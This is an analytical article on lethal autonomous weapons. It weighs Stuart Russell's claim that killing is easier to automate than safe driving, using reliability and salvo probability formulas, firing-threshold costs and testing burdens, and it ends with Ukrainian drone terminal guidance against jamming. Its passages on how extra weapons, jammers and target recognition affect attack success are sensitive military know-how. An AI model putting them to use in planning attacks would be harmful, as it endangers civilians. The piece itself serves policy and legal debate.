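# Lethal autonomous weapons: is killing easier to automate than safe operation?

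## The claim that killing is easier to automate than safe driving

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. One example would be a small drone that flies over a town, picks out a vehicle or a person with its camera and dives on it, with nobody steering it or approving the attack. States have discussed such weapons at the United Nations since 2014, mainly to settle whether a treaty should ban or restrict them. The discussion has always included the technical question of how hard these weapons are to build.

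Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the leading textbook on artificial intelligence, has argued for years that a lethal autonomous weapon is easier to build than a car that drives itself safely, because a weapon can fail often and still be useful. The general version of this view, the asymmetry claim, is that killing is technically easier to automate than safe operation in open environments. These are settings whose contents and events the designer cannot list in advance, such as city streets or battlefields.

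### How Russell has put it

In April 2015, Russell spoke to diplomats in Geneva about the feasibility of autonomous weapons. The meeting was held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapons. According to The New Atlantis (2015), whose correspondent attended, he said that software had matched humans at recognising faces and a thousand categories of object, and had surpassed them at controlling aircraft in flight. He told the delegates that physics, not AI technology, would limit these weapons. The next month he made a similar point in *Nature*, writing that the components already existed and "just need to be combined" (quoted in Elektor Magazine's *Killer Robots*). These components included the technology already demonstrated for self-driving cars.

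In that version the car was a source of parts, but in December 2017 Russell used it as a standard of comparison. He was talking to Crowder (2017), of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, about *Slaughterbots*, a short film Russell had initiated in which tiny drones hunt people by face recognition. He said building such a drone was "probably easier than building a self-driving car chip", partly because the drone had "a much lower performance requirement". He said it would have to be 90 percent reliable, "or even 50 percent would be fine".

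In 2019 Russell told the news site Vox, "Technologically, autonomous weapons are easier than self-driving cars," a line that Futurism's *Experts* repeated. *Remarks on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems to the Tweede Kamer* (Russell, 2019), prepared for the Dutch parliament, makes the claim more carefully and gives two reasons that the shorter versions tend to merge. People hold the car to a far higher standard of performance, and the car also has to work in a very wide range of complex situations. A low standard and a narrow range of situations are separate advantages, and a weapon could have only one of them. Russell also limited his statement about feasibility to "a broad class of missions", so some missions may still be out of reach.

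In an interview with the Carnegie Council (2020), an ethics institute in New York, Russell estimated how reliable a self-driving car would need to be. Engineers count reliability in nines; five nines means 99.999 percent. A taxi driver who works eight hours a day for ten years spends about 100 million seconds at the wheel, Russell said, and could make a serious mistake in any of them. A good professional makes none, which amounts to eight nines. A car with six nines would kill its passenger about once a month. He thought the public would probably want nine nines, ten times better than the professional, before accepting the technology.

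In a 2022 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, he repeated the comparison, writing that a self-driving car "cannot make any mistakes", while a weapon that works 80 percent of the time is "perfectly adequate according to military standards". If failure were a concern, the attacker could send three weapons instead of one (which helps only if the three do not all fail for the same reason). In 2023 he told the House of Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that a car needs eight nines of reliability (99.999999 percent) and a weapon typically one (90 percent), "if that". A weapon also does not need the common sense to handle a policeman and a flock of sheep on the road at once.

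Russell's figure for the weapon has ranged from 50 to 90 percent, and he has not tied it to any particular military standard. The closest he comes to evidence is a comparison with rifle fire, in a February 2023 interview with Zeta Alpha. He said that soldiers in the Second World War fired at least a thousand bullets, and possibly ten thousand, for every casualty they caused. Compared with that, he called a weapon that reaches its target and kills somebody half the time "incredibly effective". This shows that armies tolerate very high failure rates, but it shows less about drones, because a bullet costs almost nothing and a soldier has already decided where to aim it.

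The two figures also use different units. The car's eight nines apply to each second of driving, while the weapon's one nine applies to a whole attack, which may last many minutes. The numbers therefore can't be compared directly, although an attack would have to be very long for the difference in units to explain the whole gap.

### The argument step by step

Russell has never set the argument out as a numbered proof. Put together from his various statements, it goes roughly like this:

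1. All the parts of an autonomous weapon already exist, so building one takes engineering and no new science.
2. Armed forces will use a weapon that fails often.
3. The public and its regulators will not accept a car that fails more than very rarely.
4. Where two machines need similar abilities, the one that may fail often is easier to build.

So the weapon is easier to build than the car and, given similar effort, it should arrive first.

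The opening premise is fairly well supported. In the Issues in Science and Technology essay, Russell divides the weapon into a mobile platform, perception, tactical decisions and a lethal payload, and finds that each was already available by 2015. Quadcopters ranged in size from 3 centimetres to a metre. Self-driving cars used algorithms that tracked people and vehicles in video. Robots could explore and map the inside of a building, and Israel's Harpy 2, a missile that circles while it looks for a target, carried 51 pounds of explosive. Russell told Breaking Defense that colleagues who work on drones had said they could build a weapon that enters a building, finds an individual and kills them "as a class project".

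He gave Crowder a more cautious estimate. He said it might take a few months to develop a single drone that can find a particular person in a building and hand them a rose, but a miniature, mass-produced weapon that dodges and attacks in groups would need something like a wartime crash programme.

But the parts for a self-driving car existed too, so the existence of parts doesn't show that the weapon is easier to automate. Russell dates the first demonstration of a self-driving car on a freeway to 1987, and describes the decades since as work on adding nines to its reliability. If a working demonstration were enough, the self-driving car would have arrived long before the autonomous weapon. The argument therefore rests almost entirely on premises 2 and 3.

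Those two premises concern error tolerance, the rate of a given kind of failure that the people deciding on deployment will accept. Taken literally, "cannot make any mistakes" is too strong. Human drivers often make mistakes, and Russell has said that cutting the roughly 1.2 million yearly deaths in car accidents by a factor of ten would be a great thing. His own figure of nine nines also allows some failures. A weaker premise, that people tolerate far fewer failures from a car than from a weapon, supports the same conclusion and is much easier to defend.

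"Easier" here means easier to bring up to the standard at which somebody will deploy the system, so it depends on more than the software. People set that standard and could set it elsewhere. A company allowed to sell self-driving cars that crashed every week could probably have done so decades ago, and an army would still have no weapons to launch if it required each one to be 99.9999% reliable.

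To illustrate that killing and driving require similar abilities, Russell told Zeta Alpha that a self-driving car already navigates, detects pedestrians and decides where to go, so it would not be that difficult to reprogram one to run pedestrians over. The example works because almost all the difficulty of driving comes from having to protect other people, which the reprogrammed car no longer has to do. But the example leaves out the added difficulties of a battlefield, above all an opponent who hides, jams radio signals and shoots back.

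Even if killing is easier to automate than safe driving, it will be automated first only if somebody wants the weapon badly enough. Russell conceded this to the House of Lords committee, saying that most people in AI were surprised by how slowly autonomous weapons had arrived. He attributed the slow pace partly to officials' fear of breaking the law of war, and partly to the most talented researchers' refusal to do the work, in a sector that also pays far less than civilian firms.

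### What people forecast at the time

The asymmetry claim entered the debate as an answer to people who thought the weapons were a generation away. Russell recalls that around 2015 the arms control community, including the campaign group Human Rights Watch and twenty Nobel peace laureates, insisted that such weapons "could be developed within 20 to 30 years". His colleagues in robotics said "18 months, tops". Britain's Ministry of Defence thought some degree of autonomy was "probably achievable now" in some scenarios. In July 2015, Russell and thousands of other AI researchers signed an open letter that called deployment feasible "within years, not decades" (reproduced in Stop Killer Robots, 2015). When *Slaughterbots* premiered at the Geneva talks in November 2017, the Russian ambassador objected that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years.

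The short forecasts assumed that the weapons would be a military priority, a condition that later retellings often omit. Russell told Popular Science in 2015 that mass production of "some kind of intelligent weapon" could follow in 18 months if it became one. His 2017 estimate of under two years assumed an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. By 2023 he was saying that no such effort had taken place, so the forecast was never tested.

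Forecasts of long timelines have done worse. By the end of 2017, the Turkish company STM was advertising a drone, the Kargu, with "autonomous hit" capability against human targets. The company later toned down its claims, and Turkey's ambassador denied in 2023 that the drone had ever been autonomous. In July 2026, Russian drones beyond their operators' control used onboard algorithms to look for targets in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, and one killed three civilians (Moffett, 2026, *Faster, not wiser*).

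### What makes a weapon autonomous

Whether the claim is true depends a good deal on how "autonomous weapon" is defined. Russell compares such a weapon to a chess program, which people write and start but which chooses its own moves in positions nobody foresaw. In the same way, he told the Dutch parliament, an autonomous weapon's algorithm selects the specific target from sensor data after a human has started the mission. This does not require learning, let alone self-awareness.

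Other definitions would decide the question in advance. The British government long reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that can "understand higher-level intent and direction", and concluded that none existed or was likely to for many years. Such a weapon might well be harder to build than a self-driving car, and Russell complained to the Lords committee that Britain had "defined the empty set". At the other extreme, Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drone warfare, remarks in the Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021) that a landmine is a very simple form of autonomy, because it takes in a physical signal and "decides" whom to blow up. If landmines count, automating killing was already easy long before computers existed. The asymmetry claim is only interesting for weapons between these extremes, which search an area and pick out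 a target from everything else there.

The UN's group of governmental experts adopted a definition by consensus in September 2026. It covers a combination of weapons and technological components that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life and without intervention by a human operator. The International Committee of the Red Cross had welcomed the draft, calling it "workable and principled" in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari criticizes the word "capable" because it could include sensors and computers that only might contribute to an attack. In a networked force, the device that spots a target and the one that strikes it can change from one engagement to the next. The wording is not yet part of any treaty. Stanciuc (2026),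 in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that the November conference ended without a mandate to negotiate one, after Russia blocked formal negotiations, and that the talks will continue until 2028.

In practice human involvement comes in degrees, and it is useful to keep three cases apart:

- A human chooses the target. Remotely piloted drones belong here, and so do cruise missiles, which fly to coordinates that somebody has entered. So does most terminal guidance, which is software that steers a weapon through its last approach to a target, usually one that a human has chosen.
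- The machine chooses and a human can veto. The person watching serves as what Paul Scharre, an architect of US policy on these weapons, called a "human fuse" at the 2015 Geneva meeting. This requires a working radio link and enough time to use it.
- No human takes part after launch. The Harpy can circle over a designated area for up to six hours, looking for a radar signature that matches its instructions, and dive on whatever fits.

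Only the last case fully meets the definition, though the software may be much the same in all of them. Automatic target recognition, which detects objects in sensor data and classifies them as possible targets, can advise a pilot, propose a target for approval or trigger an attack. So a drone that hits its target without a pilot in the final seconds is evidence that a machine can steer itself to a target, but not yet that it can choose one.

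### What makes a car self-driving

The World Economic Forum's *Robots in war* (2016) describes a self-driving car as one that picks the route and does all the driving once you tell it where to go. No company offers this everywhere. Each limits its vehicles to an operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it intends them to work. Russell said in the Carnegie Council interview that leading groups such as Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, were getting close to the necessary reliability only in good weather, in daytime and on well-marked roads. He thought they were nowhere close to coping with Cairo or Jakarta. By early 2023 he was citing trials in San Francisco, Phoenix and several Chinese cities.

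A company can make driving easier to automate by leaving out snow, fast roads or a whole city, and add them back later. "Safe driving" may therefore mean anything from driving in a few mapped suburbs to driving on every road on earth, which is far harder. The people who launch a weapon can also restrict its mission, to one kind of vehicle or one stretch of front, but they have less control over what it will encounter there.

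### Three tasks that the debate runs together

Much of the disagreement about Russell's claim comes from treating three jobs as one.

Hitting something is the simplest task. The weapon has to reach an object that fits its instructions and strike it. The relevant failure is missing the intended target, which mainly wastes the weapon and perhaps an opportunity.

A weapon can be excellent at hitting targets and still be very bad at hitting only lawful ones. Under the law of war's rule of distinction, attackers may direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The failure that matters here is a wrongful engagement, an attack on a person or object that should not have been attacked.

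A self-driving car must operate for long periods without harming anyone. This task has no single moment of success, because a serious mistake at any point in any trip counts as a failure.

Russell's figures compare hitting something with operating without harm. When he says that 50 or 80 percent is good enough, he means that half the weapons, or four in five, reach a target and kill. The figures don't show what happens to the rest. If a fifth of the drones crash in a field, the army only wastes some money, but if they strike a wedding party, that success rate is no longer "perfectly adequate", and sending three drones instead of one makes the harm worse. Kallenborn raises a related worry that with 10,000 drones in the air, even a very small error rate can produce many errors.

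Bonnie Docherty, of Harvard Law School and Human Rights Watch, argues in The Nation's *To Preserve Our Humanity, We Must Ban Killer Robots* that better sensors and processors will not be enough to tell an active combatant from a civilian, or from a soldier who is injured or surrendering. Making that distinction "also depends on the qualitative ability to gauge human intention". If she is right, lawful killing requires some of the same understanding of people that makes driving hard, and perhaps more of it, because combatants are more likely than pedestrians to try to deceive the machine.

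Russell partly disagrees. He told the Dutch parliament that distinguishing combatants from civilians was "probably feasible in most situations, even if not perfectly accurate". He was closer to the critics on two other legal tests, saying that current AI systems probably could not judge whether an attack is necessary or whether the expected harm to civilians is out of proportion to the military gain. A human would have to make both judgements beforehand for every attack the weapon might carry out, which would limit the missions anyone could lawfully start.

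The difficulty of hitting only lawful targets also depends on the type of target. The ICRC sees a much lower risk with objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, than with objects that are military only through their current use, such as a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but has gone back to carrying passengers by the time the weapon strikes. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic combat situation in which using autonomous weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of violations. On this view, a weapon that attacks only warships may be easier to build than a safe self-driving car, but one that attacks only enemy soldiers in a town may not be.

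Russell's main reply is that this misses the danger that worries him most, which is an attacker who launches huge numbers of weapons against a population and has no interest in sparing civilians. Such an attacker only needs the weapons to hit something. Russell has come to think that campaigners made a strategic mistake by focusing on accidental targeting.

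## How much error each task allows

Russell's remark that an attacker could send three weapons instead of one rests on a standard calculation in the theory of weapons fire. Washburn (2002), in *Notes on Firing Theory*, teaching notes from the US Naval Postgraduate School, gives the general version. If shots are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the others, the chance that they all miss is the product of their separate chances of missing. When each of n weapons hits with probability p, this gives:

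probability of at least one hit = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If three weapons each work 80 percent of the time, the chance that all three fail is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent, so the chance of at least one hit is 99.2 percent. At Russell's lowest figure, 50 percent, three weapons give an 87.5 percent chance, and reaching about 99.2 percent takes seven. At 10 percent, an attacker needs 29 weapons for a 95 percent chance of a hit. An army can therefore make up for poor reliability by buying more weapons. If it cares only about hitting the target, it should choose the 50 percent weapon whenever that costs less than about 43 percent of the price of the 80 percent one.

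A car developer can't do the same, because a drive succeeds only if nothing goes badly wrong in any second of it, whereas a salvo succeeds if any one weapon does. If R is the probability of getting through one second without a serious mistake, the probability of getting through n seconds is R^n, which shrinks as n grows. Russell's taxi driver, with 100 million seconds at the wheel and eight nines of reliability, still makes one serious mistake per career on average and has only a 37 percent chance of making none. This difference in how repetition affects the two tasks is the soundest part of the asymmetry claim.

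### When all the weapons fail together

The formula no longer holds when weapons can fail for the same reason. A jammer can push every drone in a salvo off course, and a software flaw can make them all fail to detect the same camouflaged truck. Such common-cause failures have been a problem in missile defence for decades, because planners there also rely on firing several interceptors at each target.

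In October 2017 President Trump said that American interceptors could knock out a missile 97 percent of the time. War on the Rocks pointed out that four interceptors with about a 57 percent chance each do reach 97 percent together, provided that no design fault affects them all. Grego (2017), in *No, Missile Defense Will Not Work 97% of the Time*, used the test record, in which interceptors succeeded in nine of 18 attempts since 1999 and four of ten since the system nominally entered service. At 40 to 50 percent per interceptor, a warhead has a 6 to 13 percent chance of getting past four of them. If five missiles arrive together, the chance that at least one gets through is 28 to 50 percent. Grego called even this a best case, because guidance problems common to the interceptors had taken nearly a decade to diagnose and fix.

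Wilkening (1999), in *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness*, handles the problem by adding one factor. If c is the probability of a failure that affects every shot, and p is each weapon's chance of hitting when no such failure occurs, then:

probability of at least one hit = (1 − c) × [1 − (1 − p)^n]

If there is a 10 percent chance (c) that all the weapons fail together, and each otherwise succeeds 80 percent of the time, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 89.3 percent. Without that shared risk, it would be 99.2 percent. Using ten weapons raises the chance to about 90 percent, and even a thousand would not raise it above 90.

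A single cause can also make the value of p wrong for every shot. Wilkening reports that Patriot interceptors in the 1991 Gulf War probably hit only 9 to 25 percent of the time, and possibly less, far below the original estimates. Badly built Iraqi missiles had swerved by accident and shed fragments that acted as decoys. The accepted limits on a nuclear warhead's reliability and safety also treat failures as independent, according to Darby of Sandia National Laboratories, so he extended them to cover a stockpile whose ageing parts may fail together.

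Ukraine has fired Excalibur, an American artillery shell guided by satellite navigation. According to Ukrainian military assessments obtained by The Washington Post, more than half of the shells hit their targets in early 2023, but fewer than 10 percent did within months because of Russian jamming. The later figure is uncertain, because crews were firing far fewer shells by then and observers did not see where many of them landed. Patt testified to the US House Armed Services Committee that the hit rate fell even more steeply, from 70 percent to 6 percent after six weeks. If shells hit or miss independently, the chance that at least one of three hits is 87.5 percent at a 50 percent hit rate and 27 percent at a 10 percent hit rate, but shells that fly through the same jamming are not independent.

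Attackers can recover some of the lost benefit by aiming their shots at different points. In Washburn's example, an attacker has four weapons, each of which destroys anything within 7.5 units of where it lands. The attacker's estimate of the target's position has an error with a standard deviation of 7.5 units in each direction. One shot at the estimated position kills about 39 percent of the time. If the shots' errors were independent, four shots would kill 86 percent of the time, but four shots at the same point kill a little under half the time because they land close together in the wrong place. If the attacker spreads them in a square with sides of 11.7 units, they kill 80 percent of the time.

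For drones, the equivalent would be a mixture of sensors and guidance methods, which costs more than buying many copies of one design. A single weapon can also combine several methods. Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post that Britain's Storm Shadow missile was less vulnerable to jamming because it has two navigation systems besides GPS.

How much this weakens Russell's argument depends on c. He accepts a weapon that works half the time. If a common cause disabled every weapon in four attacks out of ten (c = 0.4), and each weapon otherwise worked 80 percent of the time, sending three would still succeed in almost 60 percent of attacks. But if an opponent can jam a whole front for months, c is close to 1 until somebody changes the weapon, and sending more of them achieves very little.

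### What extra weapons do to bystanders

These calculations count only hits and misses. Let q be the probability that a launched weapon carries out a wrongful engagement. The expected number of wrongful engagements from n weapons is nq. If the weapons' outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful engagement is 1 − (1 − q)^n, the same formula as for hits, with q in place of p.

If q is 5 percent, three weapons produce 0.15 wrongful engagements on average, and the chance of at least one is 14.3 percent. The table combines that 5 percent with Russell's 80 percent hit rate, so the remaining 15 percent of weapons hit nothing of importance. The 5 percent is only an illustration, since the real rate would depend on the weapon, the type of target and how many civilians were nearby.

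| Weapons sent | Chance of at least one hit | Expected wrongful engagements | Chance of at least one wrongful engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.05 | 5% |
| 2 | 96% | 0.10 | 9.8% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 0.15 | 14.3% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 0.25 | 22.6% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 0.50 | 40.1% |

The third weapon raises the chance of a hit by 3.2 percentage points but adds as much expected harm as the first. Weapons beyond the third barely raise that chance and lead to more wrongful engagements. Russell's advice to send three is therefore sound only for an attacker who is worried about misses alone.

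Common causes of error leave the average number of wrongful strikes here at nq, but they make the harm come in clusters. Three drones running the same software might all mistake the same ambulance for an army truck. If they always erred together, there would be a 5 percent chance of three wrongful strikes and a 95 percent chance of none. Incidents would be rarer but worse than with independent weapons.

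An attacker can also avoid much of the extra harm by sending the weapons one at a time and stopping after a hit, which missile defenders call shoot-look-shoot. With an 80 percent hit rate and a limit of three, the attacker launches 1.24 weapons on average and expects 0.062 wrongful engagements, compared with 0.15 if all three are launched. But this takes time, and a person or machine has to check the result of each strike. An attacker who releases a large swarm all at once can't stop after the first hit.

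The more weapons an army launches, the more reliable each one must be to spare bystanders. If 5 percent of engagements were wrongful, the 10,000 drones that worry Kallenborn would carry out 500 wrongful engagements. To expect no more than one, the attacker would need a rate of 0.01 percent, or four nines in Russell's terms, well above his single nine, which is enough for hitting targets.

### When a weapon should hold its fire

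Designers can make a weapon hit more of its targets by accepting more wrongful engagements, and vice versa. Automatic target recognition typically gives each object a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold score at which the weapon attacks. Wilkening describes the same choice for a missile defence that has to tell warheads from decoys. A lower threshold lets fewer warheads through but wastes more interceptors on decoys. The defender will usually set it low, because a missed warhead may destroy a city, which is far worse than wasting an interceptor.

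The best threshold depends on the costs of the two mistakes. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general rule of choosing the action with the lowest expected cost. For a weapon, let P be the probability that the object in view is a lawful target, Cw the cost of a wrongful engagement, and Cm the cost of a missed target. Correct decisions have zero cost.

- If the weapon attacks, the attack is wrongful with probability 1 − P, so the expected cost is (1 − P) × Cw.
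- If it holds fire, it loses a lawful target with probability P, so the expected cost is P × Cm.

Attacking is the cheaper choice when (1 − P) × Cw is less than P × Cm. Rearranged, the rule is to attack only if:

P > Cw / (Cw + Cm)

The threshold for firing depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other. If a commander in a town thinks that killing a civilian is 99 times as bad as letting an enemy soldier get away, the threshold is 99/(99 + 1), or 99 percent. The weapon should then hold fire even when the person is 98 percent likely to be a lawful target.

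A drone might protect a warship from explosive boats in waters closed to civilian traffic. A mistaken attack would probably destroy some floating debris, while a missed boat could sink the ship. If missing a boat is nine times as bad as a mistaken attack, the threshold for attacking falls to 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent, so the drone should attack some objects that are probably harmless. For an attacker who gives no weight to mistaken attacks, the threshold is zero.

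Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, argues in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) that the law of war lets an attacker accept more uncertainty when the target is more valuable. This resembles the rule above, in which a higher Cm lowers the threshold. Schmitt would also discount a target's value by the chance that the attack fails to destroy it. An unreliable weapon would then justify less risk to civilians than a reliable one, at least if its failures can hurt people.

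But Schmitt objects to treating the law as setting a single fixed level of certainty. Armed forces use phrases such as "reasonable certainty" and "near certainty", and he thinks attackers have to judge each case by its circumstances. Under the US manual he discusses, commanders are also to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. The cost formula has no such presumption, and a large enough Cm would justify attacking almost anything. An autonomous weapon needs some rule before launch, so its designers or operators have to anticipate judgements that Schmitt expects people to make case by case.

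The formula also needs an accurate P, and a classifier's score may be a poor estimate of it. Elkan notes that naive Bayes, a simple and common type of classifier, tends to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, although it usually ranks cases in the right order. A weapon with that fault could give a 99 percent probability to objects that are lawful targets far less than 99 percent of the time. Even estimates that are accurate on the training data will be too high if lawful targets are much rarer in the place of attack.

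When the software's scores distinguish lawful from unlawful targets, the tolerance for misses that Russell describes is more valuable than he suggests. An army that accepts a 50 percent hit rate can set a high threshold, let doubtful targets go and keep wrongful engagements down. A driverless car has no equally safe way of doing nothing, since braking hard on a motorway for every doubtful shape would cause crashes. But no threshold can separate a surrendering soldier from a fighting one if the software gives both the same score.

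### How much testing each claim needs

It is one thing for a machine to meet a standard and another for anyone to show that it does. Testers have a simple formula for a run of trials without a failure. If a machine succeeds in each trial with probability R, it gets through n trials in a row with probability R^n. Once that probability is below 5 percent, a clean run would be surprising for a machine no better than R, and testers say with 95 percent confidence that the real reliability is at least R. For a confidence level C, the formula and the number of trials it requires are:

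C = 1 − R^n, so n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

To show with 95 percent confidence that a weapon hits at least 80 percent of the time, an army would need ln(0.05)/ln(0.8), or 13.4, trials without a miss, which rounds up to 14. Five hits in five trials would support Russell's 50 percent, and 29 in 29 would support 90 percent. If the weapon missed once, the army would need 22 trials to support 80 percent, which it could still run in an afternoon.

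Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, applied the formula to self-driving cars. In 2013 Americans died on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. If each mile counts as a trial and each death as a failure, R is 1 − 0.0000000109. The logarithm of a number that close to 1 is almost exactly minus the failure rate, so:

n = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

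A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The fleet would have to drive all of it without a death, and one death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

Even that is only enough to show that the cars are no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculated that showing a 20 percent improvement, with an 80 percent chance of detecting it if it is real, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. A 5 percent improvement would take 215 billion miles. Testing for less serious events takes much less driving because they are much more common. Cars need 3.9 million miles without a reported injury to show that they match the human injury rate, and 1.6 million without a reported crash to show that they match the crash rate.

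According to *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), the estimates of billions of miles from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo all relied on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This doesn't affect the 275 million, which comes from the exact formula above, and it matters little for the 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock say the approximation is suitable when more than 30 failures are expected, and cars 20 percent safer than human drivers would still cause about 99 deaths over that distance. But they also apply it to larger improvements, where it is less reliable. Cars with half the human death rate would be expected to cause only about six deaths over the distance their formula gives.

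A more basic problem is that the calculation treats every mile as equivalent, although companies keep changing their software and where they drive. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion among system safety specialists, agreed that this assumption is normally wrong. He still found the calculation useful, because a company that lacks enough evidence under ideal assumptions certainly lacks it under real ones. But he complained that the RAND approach ignores everything engineers know about a car before it reaches the road. Another objection in the discussion was that net failure rates leave out public concerns such as negligent driving or a shift of risk from one group of people to another.

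Changing conditions are also a problem for weapons testers, and an opponent makes the problem worse. Fourteen hits on a test range show only that a weapon works on that range. Excalibur would have passed many such tests shortly before it stopped working in Ukraine. But fourteen trials are few enough to repeat after every software update and every new type of jammer, whereas driving 275 million miles each time would not be feasible.

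Much of this advantage disappears once the army has to show that the weapon spares people. Fourteen trials without a wrongful engagement are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a wrongful engagement rate as high as 19 percent. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 5 percent takes 59 such trials. Showing that it is below 1 percent takes 299, and below 0.1 percent takes 2,995. The trials would have to include civilians, ambulances and people trying to surrender, or convincing stand-ins for them, because a test without them can't show whether the weapon would spare them.

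### Why attacks and miles don't compare

The ratio of 275 million miles to 14 trials, about 20 million to one, means very little as a measure of how much harder the car is to prove safe, because the choice of unit is arbitrary. The same distance could be counted as 27.5 million taxi rides of ten miles each, or as about 40 billion seconds at 25 miles per hour, which would change the ratio but not the car's safety.

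The two numbers also measure different failures, missed targets in the 14 trials and deaths in the 275 million miles. A fairer comparison would count the people each machine wrongly kills over the same number of missions or hours. With human drivers, about one ten-mile ride in 9 million kills somebody. To show that it meets the same standard per mission, a weapon would need 27.5 million missions without a wrongful death, the same as the number of ten-mile rides the car needs. No army asks for anything like this, so the gap in the burden of proof comes largely from what people demand of each machine.

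A rate per attack also leaves out how many correct decisions a weapon has to make before it strikes. A weapon that flies straight to a tank picked out by a human may have to recognise only one object, while one that searches a town for an hour may pass a thousand bystanders and must not attack any of them. If its chance of wrongly attacking any given bystander is one in ten thousand, and the errors are independent, it has only about a 90 percent chance of passing all thousand without attacking one. This is the same R^n calculation as for the car, so the chance falls with each additional person the weapon passes.

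## How drones complete an attack without a pilot

Drones in Ukraine now regularly fly the last part of an attack by themselves, usually towards a target that a person has chosen. *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (New York Times, 2025) describes one such attack on Borysivka, an occupied village at the Russian border. Ukrainian troops thought that a Russian drone team had moved into warehouses there. One pilot attacked twice with ordinary drones, but Russian jammers stopped both. For the third attempt, a pilot called Lipa flew a Bumblebee, a small four-rotor drone from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Lipa and his navigator found the building, checked it against a map and handed control to the software. The drone lost contact with them during its dive but carried on and exploded against an outside wall. It was unclear whether it had hurt anyone.

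Two people had already decided to attack the warehouse, a large target that didn't move, so the software only had to replace the pilot for the dive.

### What software does at each stage

A drone attack has four stages: reaching the area, finding a possible target, choosing to attack it, and making the final approach. By the end of 2025, software could do some of the work at each stage, but The New York Times knew of no drone that automated every step of a mission. Drones under full human control were still far more common and caused most of the wounds.

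A pilot normally flies a short-range drone, called a first-person-view (FPV) drone, to the area by hand while watching video from its camera. Long-range drones follow routes planned beforehand by people. When satellite navigation fails, some can work out their position by comparing the ground below with stored maps. Ukraine also sends "middle strike" drones up to 200 kilometres behind the front. According to the Ukrainian defence ministry, as reported in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*, an operator flies these to a chosen area, where software takes over the navigation and looks for targets.

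Automatic target recognition software finds possible targets. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, studied this software in *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. She put its range in combat at about 1 kilometre on average, up from 300 metres. Classifying an object doesn't settle whether to attack it. One Ukrainian system in her study recognises civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks, and a person, or a rule that a person wrote, has to determine which of them the drone should hit.

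People still chose the targets when Bondar wrote, and the Bumblebee still needed a person to designate its target at the end of 2025. But X-Drone, a Ukrainian company, has trained software that lets some long-range drones search for a stationary target, such as an oil-storage tank, and hit it without a pilot. This comes close to an autonomous weapon system, because the software picks the particular tank after launch. An oil tank is also about the easiest kind of target to pick, since it can't move or hide, and the software doesn't have to recognize a surrender.

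The final approach is the stage that Ukraine has automated most widely, mainly because of jamming.

### How jamming created the demand

An FPV pilot depends on a radio link that carries commands to the drone and video back. A jammer blocks the link with radio noise, and an ordinary drone then usually crashes. According to CSIS, Russian forces put portable jammers around their most valuable equipment, each covering 200 to 300 metres, so pilots tended to lose the drone just before it reached its target. Hills and buildings can also block the signal, and Ukraine's own jammers often interfere with Ukrainian drones. Even when the link works, the video may be delayed by two or three seconds, in which time a truck travelling at 50 kilometres an hour moves about 30 to 40 metres.

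Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer, flew with a Ukrainian FPV team for six months up to early 2025 and came away "a bit disillusioned", Axe recalls in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026). Jajcay complained that the drones were very easy to jam. Axe thinks terminal guidance has since largely solved this problem.

With terminal guidance, the pilot locks the software onto the target from outside the jammer's range, and the software flies the drone the rest of the way. Small attack drones can reach 70 miles an hour. At that speed they cross 300 metres in about ten seconds, so the software only has to replace the pilot for about that long to get past a portable jammer.

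Both armies also got around jamming without automating anything, by using fibre-optic drones. These trail a cable that carries the signals, so the pilot keeps control until impact. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), both sides turned to them in 2024 and early 2025 while struggling with automatic guidance. The armies needed a way to keep steering a drone when the radio failed, which didn't require software to judge what the drone was about to hit.

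Jamming is also only one way to stop a drone. An officer of Ukraine's First Corps Azov estimated in an interview that jamming makes up about 10 percent of all efforts against drones (Altman, 2026). The rest includes interceptor drones, soldiers with shotguns, and nets, which can stop a drone whether or not a pilot is steering it.

### Why the last seconds are a narrow task

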